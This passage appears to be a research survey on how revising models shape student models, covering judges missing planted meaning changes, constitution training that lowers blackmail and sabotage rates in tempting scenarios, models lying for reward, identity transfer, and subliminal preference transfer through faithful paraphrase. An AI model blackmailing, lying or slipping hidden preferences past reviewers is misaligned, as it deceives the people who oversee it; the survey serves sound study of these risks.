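The expert's comments may have prompted some of these changes, since they often dealt with content and so conflicted with an instruction to fix only grammar. The students had the same comments and changed far less, although people revising their own essays have a reason to keep their own voice. In most training pipelines a model writes the draft, so the draft already sounds like a model and the shift in style would probably be smaller.

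All three models moved the essays' meaning in much the same direction. Measuring carry-over by comparing two revisers would therefore miss any habit they share, and the study suggests that revisers have a lot in common.

Revisers can leave text alone when instructed to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models faulty code whose smallest correct fix was known, and found that they often rewrote parts that worked. An explicit instruction to preserve the original substantially reduced this unnecessary rewriting for most models.

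A developer might rely on a judge to catch revisions that change a draft's meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested judges on 80 passages, planting one altered claim in each, such as "always" in place of "often". Gemma 4 31B then reworded the text around the altered sentence, with instructions to keep every other claim and qualification. A review of 24 of these rewrites found that 20 might have changed the meaning further. Four judges were asked whether the passages kept their original meaning. They wrongly approved the planted change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding text was reworded than when it was left unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved one passage while describing the change from "often" to "always" as minor. Giving judges a short checklist of what to look for sharply reduced wrong approvals. Without one, a fluent rewrite seems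 to make an altered claim more likely to pass a filter and enter the student's training data.

### Evidence that written values do reach the student

Revisers add a good deal that no principle calls for, but the principles can still matter. Several experiments show that training on written values can change behavior well beyond the training examples.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this with their scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases at the start. They trained it on several kinds of data:

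| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| An AI resists temptation in scenarios much like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also discuss the values at stake | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | 3 million | about 1% |

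In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, so none of the student's training examples show an AI in the position the test puts it in. The student evidently learned something more general than which action to take in a familiar scene. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution together with stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

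These results don't separate the constitution's values from Claude's. Claude wrote the advice, rewrote it and then learned from it, and the researchers tried no other reviser. The tempting scenarios come closer to separating them. Claude wrote one set of answers that discussed values and one that didn't, and the difference came from an added system prompt that the researchers removed before training. Since Claude wrote both sets, much of the improvement from 15% to 3% must come from the instructions. But both sets also contain whatever Claude contributes regardless of instructions, so comparing them can't reveal it.

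In one published example of the advice, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defenses should be allowed to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and leaves the decision to the people responsible, which fits a constitution that stresses human oversight. It also thanks the architect for thinking carefully and closes by offering more help. The student trained on the whole response, including both the deference to human oversight and these courtesies.

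Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used fresh answers and a wider range of documents. They wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters such as "loving", "sarcastic" and "flourishing", the last of which puts the good of humanity first. The training had two stages:

1. GLM 4.5 Air, with the constitution in its prompt, answered a set of questions. The student answered the same questions without it. DPO then trained the student to prefer GLM's answers to its own.
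2. The student wrote 12,000 texts in its new character, including descriptions of itself and conversations with a copy of itself, and trained on them by SFT.

The researchers measured character without relying on what a model says about itself. They gave the model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge guessed the choice from the reply, and 25,000 such trials produced a ranking of traits. Before training, the rankings of the three students (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the "loving" constitution, the average was 0.87.

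The three models may have converged on the constitution, on GLM's way of acting it out, or on both. GLM wrote every chosen answer and the student wrote every rejected one, so DPO would have rewarded GLM's own habits too. GLM was also the judge. The constitution mattered, because changing it while keeping the same teacher changed the student. The "flourishing" constitution made Llama more concerned with ethics, and the "loving" one made it gentler. But the experiment used only one teacher, so it can't show how much of either character came from GLM.

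Other changes are hard to trace to the text of the constitutions. The "flourishing" constitution describes an assistant that tells hard truths, yet Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 after training on that constitution. The score fell by a similar amount with the "loving" constitution. The cause could be GLM's answers or the fine-tuning itself.

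In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained a student model without an outside writer. The student wrote its own answers to open-ended questions about risky decisions. A frozen copy of the same model, with a constitution in its prompt, assigned probabilities to each token of those answers, and training moved the student's probabilities toward the copy's. The constitution was unusually exact, specifying risk aversion by the formula u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is an amount in dollars and u is its value to the agent. Under this formula, a coin flip for $100 is worth about as much as a sure $38, so the agent should take a sure $40 over the flip, but it should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

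The disposition carried over to menus of gambles with stated odds, which the training questions never included. The best students based on two Qwen models chose correctly on altered versions of these menus 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard menus. With two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. No other model's text was used, so the written values account for much of the change.

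All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but training instilled it much more fully in the Gemma models. The amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than most details of the text, although plain statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four than step-by-step procedures. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question near the point where the formula rates the options equally. All four also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, a side effect that can't have come from another model's habits.

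Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic texts that discuss a specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of behavior. Models fine-tuned on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier texts had discussed.

These studies are good evidence that the written principles matter. None of them tests how much the choice of reviser matters, because none gives the same principles and drafts to two different revisers. De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment comes closest, and in it the choice of reviser affected even the strength of the trait that the instructions asked for.

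## Writing style and claimed identity

The choice of reviser is most visible in writing style. Principles rarely mention dashes, word length or how to open a paragraph, leaving these to the reviser. Such habits are easy to measure in the draft, the revision and the student's answers. Researchers have also recently tested whether a student that learns to write like Claude will say that it is Claude, or act as Claude would.

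### What rewriting does to a text

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The stories averaged 244 words and came from oral histories, Reddit and similar sources. Each model received three requests for each story: to improve it, to improve it while keeping the author's voice, and simply to rewrite it. Van Nuenen tracked 13 features of style, and under the plain request to improve, all three models moved all 13 in the same direction. Some of the average changes were large:

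| Feature | Change after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Emotional words | +14% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

Dashes were rare in the original stories, which inflates the first figure, but the share of stories with at least one dash still rose from 26% to 72%. One story about a breakup opened with "We'd been friends since year 9", which GPT-5.4 changed to "We had been friends since Year 9". Rewritten stories also had more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back", and fewer words that spell out reasoning, such as "because".

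A bare request to rewrite, without the word "improve", changed the same 13 features in the same directions, by slightly more on average. Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%, and seemed to limit additions more than removals. The increases in emotional words and word length fell by about half, while the loss of first-person pronouns fell by only 10% to 15%.

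The rewrites were also more alike than the originals. Across a wider set of 58 features, Claude's rewrites reduced variation between stories in 78% of the features, Gemini's in 74% and GPT-5.4's in 60%. A student trained on revisions like these would learn from a narrower range of writing than the drafts contained, which could affect it even if no single habit stood out.

The models changed the writing in a common direction, but the choice of model still affected the result. Measured in standard deviations, Gemini's changes were on average more than twice as large as GPT-5.4's. Claude's rewrites had about nine more sentences than the originals, while Gemini's and GPT-5.4's had four or five fewer.

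A written critique may restrain a reviser somewhat. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the models increased emotional language more when they revised without the expert's comments than with them. The models still replaced far more words than the students did. On a measure of how much word frequencies change between drafts, the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48 even with the comments, and many of GPT-5-mini's scored above 0.7.

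### Whose signature a revised text carries

When a model wrote the draft, the revision may contain traces of both that model and the reviser. Researchers look for such traces by training a classifier to tell which model wrote a text. A model's writing signature is the set of features of wording, format and length that make this possible.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by guessing. Stock phrases account for part of this accuracy. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", and Claude often used "according to the text". Formatting also contributes, since a classifier given answers with every word blanked out, leaving only headings, bullets, bold type and similar marks, was right 73.1%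 of the time.

They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase all the answers and trained a new classifier on the paraphrases, which still identified the original writer 91.4% of the time. When GPT-4o mini condensed each answer into a one-paragraph summary, accuracy fell to 58.1%. Evidently a model's choice of what to include is part of its signature, and that part survives a paraphrase that keeps the content. The test can't show how much of GPT-4o mini's own signature entered the text, because every paraphrase would have had it.

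Newer models give similar results. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of eight model families an answer came from. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier was right for 81.4% of unedited answers and 71.9% of fully paraphrased ones. Removing formatting, punctuation, capitals, and the opening and closing words from the paraphrases lowered accuracy to 55.9%.

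Modarres and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could tell which of the eight models had done a task, using several kinds of task, including rewriting, which is closer to a reviser's work. It was right for 95.3% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, but for only 35.9% of rewriting tasks. They attribute the drop to the supplied text, which leaves a model less room for its own habits. If so, experiments with answers written from scratch overstate how much style a reviser contributes. However, the comparison uses 40 rewriting prompts, and the classifier was trained on other collections of prompts, so it may have missed habits that appear mainly in rewriting.

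The drafting model's style can also remain after a person revises the draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a model's drafts to suit their own style. The edited texts were still more similar to the model's writing than to what people wrote without help.

Other results make the drafter's signature look more fragile. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers to identify whether Claude, Gemini, GPT or Grok had written a summary. The classifiers named the wrong model for about 14% of the original summaries. After rewriting, they failed to name the original writer for 61% to 86%, depending on the rewriting method. It was harder to make them attribute a rewrite to a specific model chosen in advance. The best existing method succeeded 33.1% of the time, and a rewriter trained for the purpose succeeded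 60.8% of the time.

These figures probably differ from those of Sun and colleagues because the classifiers were trained on different kinds of text. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on paraphrases, so it could find whatever traces of the first writer remained. The classifiers Yuan and colleagues used were trained on unmodified summaries, and apparently failed to recognize the same writer once the text was altered. A student is more like the first classifier, because it trains on the revisions themselves and can pick up any regularity in them.

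The evidence is less clear on whether the reviser's signature replaces the drafter's. In one test by Yuan and colleagues, a Gemma model rewrote news summaries, and classifiers attributed its rewrites to the chosen model 54% of the time. When the classifiers could also answer "Gemma", the figure fell to 27%, which would be expected if many of the rewrites sounded like Gemma. But adding Qwen as a possible answer instead lowered the figure to 31%, even though Qwen had done none of the rewriting. The rewrites may simply have resembled a small open model's writing more than a commercial model's.

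### What the student's own writing sounds like

A model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's signature almost intact. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same pretrained Qwen model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two students' answers apart 98.9% of the time. They also trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same conversations generated by ChatGPT. The classifier's accuracy in distinguishing those two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of what the classifier could detect therefore came from the training text rather than the student's original model. Signatures carried over much more consistently than length did in *LLM See, LLM Do*, perhaps because a signature combines many small habits while length is a single number.

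Students can still be told apart from their teachers, though. Modarres and colleagues compared three smaller models with their larger teachers. A classifier told teacher from student about 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and nearly always for a Mistral pair.

Later training doesn't necessarily remove the signature. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* examined twelve public models that descend from two Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Ten of them had since been trained further with rewards or self-play, without any more text from R1. A method that uses only part-of-speech sequences identified R1 as the source for all twelve, on both mathematical and conversational questions. It correctly did not name R1 as the source for the two Qwen models from before the R1 training. A developer who revises data early in training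 therefore can't count on later stages to erase the reviser's sentence patterns. Later training might even strengthen them if its judges reward a familiar style.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a student model's teacher by measuring how probable each candidate teacher's text is under the student, then subtracting the same measure for an earlier version of the student. In controlled tests with 19 students, the true teacher scored highest almost every time. Without the subtraction, the method never identified two of the three teachers. The paper also reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models do, and that students trained on their output do the same. A reviser could introduce a quirk like this into thousands of answers without a human reader noticing.

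In these tests, the student learns directly from one teacher's fresh answers, and Rawat and colleagues leave pipelines with a rewriting step to future work. It is an open question whether their method would identify the drafter or the reviser if a student were trained on one model's drafts and another's revisions.

Indirect evidence suggests that a model can pick up a reviser's style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that when a second model takes over a conversation, its replies drift toward the first model's style. The drift shrank when an outside model paraphrased the earlier turns. When a third model rewrote those turns in its own style, the replies moved toward the third model's style. These effects occurred within a conversation, without any training, so they show only that a model that picks up style from its context can pick it up from whichever model last rewrote the text.

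### Students that take the teacher's name

In July 2026, researchers tested whether training a student model on ordinary answers that mention no model could change the name it gives for itself. They took 1,000 everyday requests from No Robots, a public dataset with answers written by people, and collected new answers to the same requests from six models. They removed any item that referred to AI or to a model's identity. They then fine-tuned open models on each set of answers, and on the human answers as a control, and asked each student 22 questions about its identity, such as who it worked for, eight times each.

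The clearest results came from the pretrained version of OLMo-3-32B. It claimed to be Claude in 52.8% of samples after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, 54.0% after training on the newer Claude Sonnet 5's answers, and 2.8% after training on the human answers. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on the names it gave for itself.

The GPT results show why the human control matters. Before fine-tuning, OLMo claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of samples. Training on human answers raised that to 45.5%, partly because OLMo now named some model more often, and training on GPT-4o's answers raised it to 70.5%. Comparing only with the model before fine-tuning would have meant attributing the full increase of about 45 points to GPT-4o's text, even though training on human answers alone produced an increase of about 20 points.

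The researchers trace the effect to pretraining. Recent models were pretrained on large amounts of text by ChatGPT and Claude, often with the speaker's name attached, so they may have learned which name goes with which style. Fine-tuning on Claude's prose then makes the student more likely to speak as the character who usually writes that way, and to use that character's name, even if the name never appears in the fine-tuning data.

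Several observations fit this explanation. OLMo-3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, and training on DeepSeek's answers had little effect on the claimed name. Across nine pretrained models, the effect was larger in those with more recent training data. After training on GPT-4o's answers, all of them except Pythia claimed to be GPT significantly more often. Students also tended to name older and better-known versions than the one that had taught them. One large Qwen model, trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This last observation is the strongest support, because a student that had identified its teacher from the text should have named the right version. The evidence is still circumstantial, since nobody removed the ChatGPT and Claude text from a pretraining collection to see whether the effect disappeared.

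Ten chat models, which had already been through their developers' training, gave much more uneven results. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3.5 model changed their names most readily. Nemotron models hardly changed, and GPT-OSS changed only by claiming to be GPT more often. Explicit training on a name probably protects some of these models, since the pretrained versions of two of them changed names much more readily. The student in Constitutional AI was a pretrained model without this protection. But it learned from a single in-house assistant in 2022, before the web held much text by chat models, so little of the text that the proposed mechanism depends on would have existed.

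Each of these results comes from a single training run. With 176 samples per student, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 52.8% and 2.8% is far too large to be.

### The "caveman" rewrite

The experiments described so far used fresh answers, but one further condition used rewritten ones. It comes closest to testing whether a model trained on revised text still takes on the drafter's name. The researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English and remove all formatting. For example, a list of territories by country became a text beginning "Me talk place names by country." The researchers then took the three chat models that had shown the largest shift toward Claude and trained them on the rewritten answers instead.

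In two of the three students, nearly all of the effect vanished, so the cue for them was Claude's wording and formatting. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on the original answers had raised claims to be Claude by 66 points, and training on the caveman versions still raised them by 28. DeepSeek-V3.1 seems to have responded to the substance as well, such as which points Claude chose to make. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a paraphrase that keeps the content keeps much of the signature.

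So a reviser can stop a student from adopting the drafter's name if it changes the style drastically enough. But no developer would want an assistant that talks like this, and a normal revision keeps far more of the draft's style. The test also provides little evidence about whether students would adopt the reviser's name instead. GPT-4.1-mini was writing in a style that belongs to no assistant, so its text gave students few cues they might have associated with GPT.

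### When the writer imitates another model

In the July experiments, the answers sounded like the model that wrote them. A follow-up in August 2026 separated the writer from the style by having the teacher models imitate one another. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the same 1,000 requests in the style of each of the other two. In half of the conditions the prompt named the model to imitate, and in the other half it gave three unlabeled examples of that model's answers. Fine-tuning three students (a pretrained Qwen3.5 model, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B) on these answers produced 36 models.

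The researchers measured style with a classifier that could tell the three teachers' ordinary answers apart 82.1% of the time. They compared every imitation with the same teacher's ordinary answers, and every student with a student trained on those ordinary answers.

| Average change from imitation | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Teachers' writing, toward the imitated model | +13.7 |
| Students' writing, toward the imitated model | +10.6 |
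| Students' claims to be the imitated model | +0.3 |

About 78% of the change in the teachers' writing carried over to the students' writing, but the students' claims about identity barely changed. They still named the family of the model that had actually written the answers 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did.

The imitations may have been too weak to change which model the students claimed to be. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still found more of the true writer than of the imitated model in the student's prose. The most successful imitation is partial evidence against this explanation. When Gemini imitated GPT-4o from examples, its own writing moved 37.5 points. The researchers repeated this condition with three training runs per student, and the students' writing moved 30.5 points on average. Their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, which is indistinguishable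 from zero. If the measured style controlled the name, a 30.5-point shift in style should have had some effect on it.

The researchers suggest that the features of a text that a classifier detects as style are partly different from those that prompt a model to give a name. The caveman result is compatible with this, since a rewrite into broken English could remove both sets of features, while an imitation changes the obvious habits and leaves subtler ones. But nobody has identified the subtler cues, and they could as easily be in the content of the answers as in the wording.

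Some of the 17.7-point gap may come from identity that a student already had and kept, rather than identity it learned. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS nearly always gave their own names, and training on human answers suppressed this more than training on model answers did. GPT-OSS, for instance, already called itself a GPT model. This problem does not affect the near-zero change in claims to be the imitated model, because both students in that comparison learned from the same writer.

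DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. When Gemini imitated Claude by name, the balance of DeepSeek's identity claims moved 28 points from Gemini toward Claude. With unlabeled examples, the balance moved 16 points, even though the examples changed DeepSeek's writing more.

The results suggest that telling a reviser to write in another model's voice would change the student's style more than the identity it claims. This is an inference, because the teachers in the follow-up wrote all their answers from scratch. A reviser works from a draft that contains another model's actual sentences, which may contain cues that an imitation lacks.

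### Whether values come with the name

A student that calls itself Claude might have learned only the name, or it might also have taken on some of Claude's attitudes. The July researchers tested this with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 chat model, which claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of samples after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. They asked it 20 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, five times each.

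The fine-tuned model's political stance did not match the identity it claimed. The two teachers, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, while every fine-tuned version of Qwen did so significantly more often. The version trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its replies, whereas each teacher hedged in all five of its own.

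The training answers dealt with everyday requests and presumably contained little about Taiwan, so the test shows that the name alone did not transfer Claude's political stance. It did not cover a reviser rewriting answers about politics, where the reviser's views could enter the text directly.

Training data can also pass on a teacher's values without naming the teacher. Tang and Yen, who found that teachers' attitudes to harm survived paraphrasing, also selected individual words that reflected differences between those teachers. After Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the text, 63% to 66% of those words still reflected the differences. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that even a teacher's preference for an animal can pass through faithful paraphrases. A reviser may therefore change a student's writing style or claimed identity without changing its values,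 or the reverse.

The same question arises outside the laboratory with two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Users have reported that both call themselves Claude, and Anthropic has said that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, trained on millions of exchanges with Claude. In July 2026, another group of researchers added a line to each model's system prompt giving it a name, and checked whether its behavior changed with the name. If training on Claude's text had given a model a distinct Claude character, naming it Claude should bring that character out.

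When GLM was told that it was Claude, its share of uncensored answers on sensitive Chinese topics rose from 17% to 85%, and its rate of lying in scenarios that offered a reward for lying fell from well over 60% to 22%. These changes don't clearly reflect Claude's values, because control prompts that didn't mention Claude moved both rates in the same direction. Telling GLM that a Western company had built it raised uncensored answers to between 62% and 81%. Giving it other assistant identities, including its own, reduced lying to between 20% and 40%, and a prompt that contained only the date reduced it to 43%.

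The sign most specific to Claude was in the phrasing. The researchers counted four verbal habits in replies to the lying scenarios:

| Share of replies with | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM, no name given | GLM told it is Claude | Kimi, no name given | Kimi told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opening like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% |
| "Genuinely" | 92% | 28% | 69% | 56% | 48% |
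| "I appreciate" | 1% | 11% | 61% | 21% | 23% |
| A long dash | 0% | 54% | 93% | 95% | 92% |

GLM moved toward Claude's real habits on the first two counts but away from them on the other two, as though it had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. The researchers chose the phrases by hand, so another selection might give a different impression.

Kimi behaved differently. With no system prompt, it said it was Claude in 4 of 10 runs, yet when told that it was Claude, it agreed in only 5 of 10. The name it was given didn't change its phrasing or its honesty. It almost never lied under any name, so in that respect it resembled GPT-5.2 as well as Claude. The researchers mostly couldn't measure Kimi's own stance on China, because a filter on Moonshot's servers blocked 40 of the 48 sensitive requests before they reached the model. When the researchers repeated the identity questions three days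 later, Kimi didn't claim to be Claude in any of 40 attempts, so Moonshot had probably changed something.

This evidence doesn't establish how Claude's name got into either model. It could have come from training on Claude's answers or from the public web, which now contains plenty of Claude's writing. Most of the seven models tested accepted nearly any name the prompt gave them, and some developers train their models to stop saying that they are ChatGPT, which makes the models more likely to give other names. A developer trying to identify which model revised a dataset would learn more from the student's sentence patterns than from asking the student who it is.

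## Preferences passed on through faithful paraphrase

A reviser's preferences are harder to detect than its dashes, which can be counted, because a preference can reach a student model through text in which a careful reader finds no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, first released in July 2025 and published in Nature in April 2026.

In the best-known experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell the teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher continued short lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded every reply that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the owl prompt. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the model did before fine-tuning.

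In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspects that some meaningful references to the trait stayed in the number data. Cloud replies that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with the trait.

Revised answers are very different from lists of numbers, though, because a reviser writes sentences on a subject someone else has already chosen.

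### Rewording with the meaning held fixed

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model still passes a preference to a student model when the teacher may change only the wording of a text. Their experiment involves rewriting, so it is closer to what a reviser does than the number experiments are. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unconnected with animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects.
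2. The teacher paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times. Its system prompt said that it loved a certain animal, thought about it all the time and should imbue its answers with that love. The task prompt pulled the other way, demanding a faithful paraphrase and adding, "You are a lens, not a filter".
3. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also dropped any paraphrase containing a word from a list tied to the animal. For dolphins, the list included "ocean", "dive" and "sonar".
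4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases, passing over the data ten times.
5. They asked the student 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each.

For the control, they repeated everything with a teacher that had no system prompt, and put its paraphrases through the same fidelity filter.

In a second version, the sentences were hostile to the animal, as in "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The researchers ran this version without the list of animal words and only for dolphins and eagles, the two animals with the largest effects in the first version.

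| Animal | Sentences | Before training | After neutral paraphrases | After the animal-lover's paraphrases | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | Unrelated | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | Unrelated | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | Unrelated | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
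| Wolf | Unrelated | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| Dolphin | Hostile | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | +18.1 (11.6 to 24.6) |
| Eagle | Hostile | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | +12.8 (7.5 to 18.1) |

The difference for owls is not statistically significant, although owls gave the famous result with numbers. In an earlier draft of the study, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, dog-loving and fly-loving teachers had no significant effect either. The neutral control mattered most for eagles. Training on neutral paraphrases made the model choose eagles about 5 points more often, so a before-and-after comparison would have put the effect at 16.5 points instead of 11.1.

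The hostile sentences gave almost the same results as the unrelated ones. A student model trained on thousands of insults to dolphins chose dolphins more often if a model with a preference for dolphins had paraphrased the insults. Exposure to the word "dolphin" alone can't explain this, because paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral model had no significant effect.

The dolphin-loving teacher occasionally softened the insults. For example, it paraphrased a sentence about dolphins "competing violently for mates" to say they were "passionately vying". But when a second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored samples of the hostile paraphrases, it rejected only 1% to 2% of those the first judge had accepted. Among those rejected, the researchers found seven softened or reversed sentences for dolphins and two for eagles, at most 0.3% of the accepted sample. No person checked the accepted paraphrases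 more widely, so subtler shifts in meaning remain possible.

The wording did differ between teachers. In the unrelated sentences, the eagle-loving teacher used "countless" 24 times and the neutral one used it once. Such counts are hard to interpret because the 10,000 paraphrases came from only about 1,000 sentences, so repeating the same phrasing for a few sentences could produce most of the gap. Gisler and colleagues also ran no statistical tests on individual words.

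### How far the test resembles revision

The teacher got its preference from a rather emphatic sentence in its system prompt, whereas a real reviser's leanings come from training and are probably milder. The teacher and student were the same model, and the only trait tested was a favorite animal. The intervals in the table reflect variation between questions, not between training runs, so another run might rank the animals differently.

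In most revision pipelines, the student never sees the draft or the reviser's instructions. Here the student's prompt contained both the paraphrasing instruction and the original sentence, so it saw everything the teacher saw except the declaration of love. That may have helped the preference transfer. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer weakens when the student's task prompt is worded differently from the teacher's. This finding has caused some confusion, because *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) lists paraphrasing among the small changes that destroy the signal, which seems to contradict the dolphin result. According to Gisler and colleagues, however, Schrodi and colleagues had paraphrased the student's prompts, not the teacher's answers.

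The effect also appears in Llama-3.1-8B, not only in OpenAI's model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed a Llama model with a preference for tigers to paraphrase the Alpaca dataset while preserving its meaning. A Llama student trained on the paraphrases acquired the preference. The Alpaca dataset is closer to what a reviser handles than single sentences about microscopes, but the same model again served as both paraphraser and student.

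It is also unclear what these students acquire. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when every teacher favors its animal, the test can't distinguish a preference for the animal from a tendency to mention it. Blank and colleagues observed that their cat students never answered "cat" when asked for their least favorite animal, which suggests a real preference.

The tests could also miss some effects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers with 30 different favorite colors to train students, and found that preferences for similar colors also transferred strongly, sometimes more strongly than the preference for the teacher's own favorite. A test that counts only owls would miss a shift toward another bird, similar to the shift from tigers to lions that Dong and colleagues saw.

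### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After training slightly changes the teacher's parameters, if the student takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't point away from the teacher's change.

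Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, x an input, and f(x; θ) the scores that a model with parameters θ gives to its possible outputs.

1. The teacher's training moves it to θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is small.
2. Let J be the table of how fast each score on x changes as each parameter changes, measured at θ₀. The teacher's scores on x have then shifted by about εJd.
3. The student is still at θ₀ and trains to match those scores, so its error is exactly this shift. With squared error, ½‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + εd)‖², the gradient is about −εJᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped.
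4. The student steps against the gradient with learning rate η, and so moves by Δ = ηεJᵀJd.
5. The dot product of two movements is negative when they point in opposing directions. Here it is d·Δ = ηε dᵀJᵀJd = ηε‖Jd‖², a positive number times a squared length, which can't be negative.

With ordinary next-token training, an extra matrix appears between Jᵀ and J. It can't make the result negative either, so the conclusion holds.

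None of these steps depends on what x is about. If a gradient step on some objective produced the teacher's change, then a small enough student step toward the teacher leaves the student no worse on that objective, and usually slightly better, even when x is unrelated to that objective. The guarantee is weak because the pull may be tiny, or zero if the teacher's change doesn't affect its scores for x.

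A toy model illustrates this pull. It has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its score for "owl" is a, and its score for the number 087 is a + 2b. The teacher's training raises a to 0.1, so both scores rise to 0.1. The student trains only on the teacher's score for 087. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the student's a by 0.01 and its b by 0.02, so its owl score rises to 0.01 without any data about owls.

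If the student is instead wired so that its owl score is −a, the same step on the same data lowers that score to −0.01. The proof rules this out by using the same J for teacher and student. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) notes in its derivation that this holds because both start from the same parameters. Without a shared start, the student's step can raise or lower its owl score.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which the pull lasts for hundreds of steps. The teacher is a small network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three spare outputs that its training ignores. After the teacher has learned the digits, a student with the teacher's starting parameters trains only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognize digits.

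### Which assumptions a revision pipeline breaks

The theorem covers only a single step of fine-tuning, which usually takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that J changes as the student's parameters change, so later steps are not guaranteed to move the student toward the teacher. Most developers also use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step separately and can make the dot product negative.

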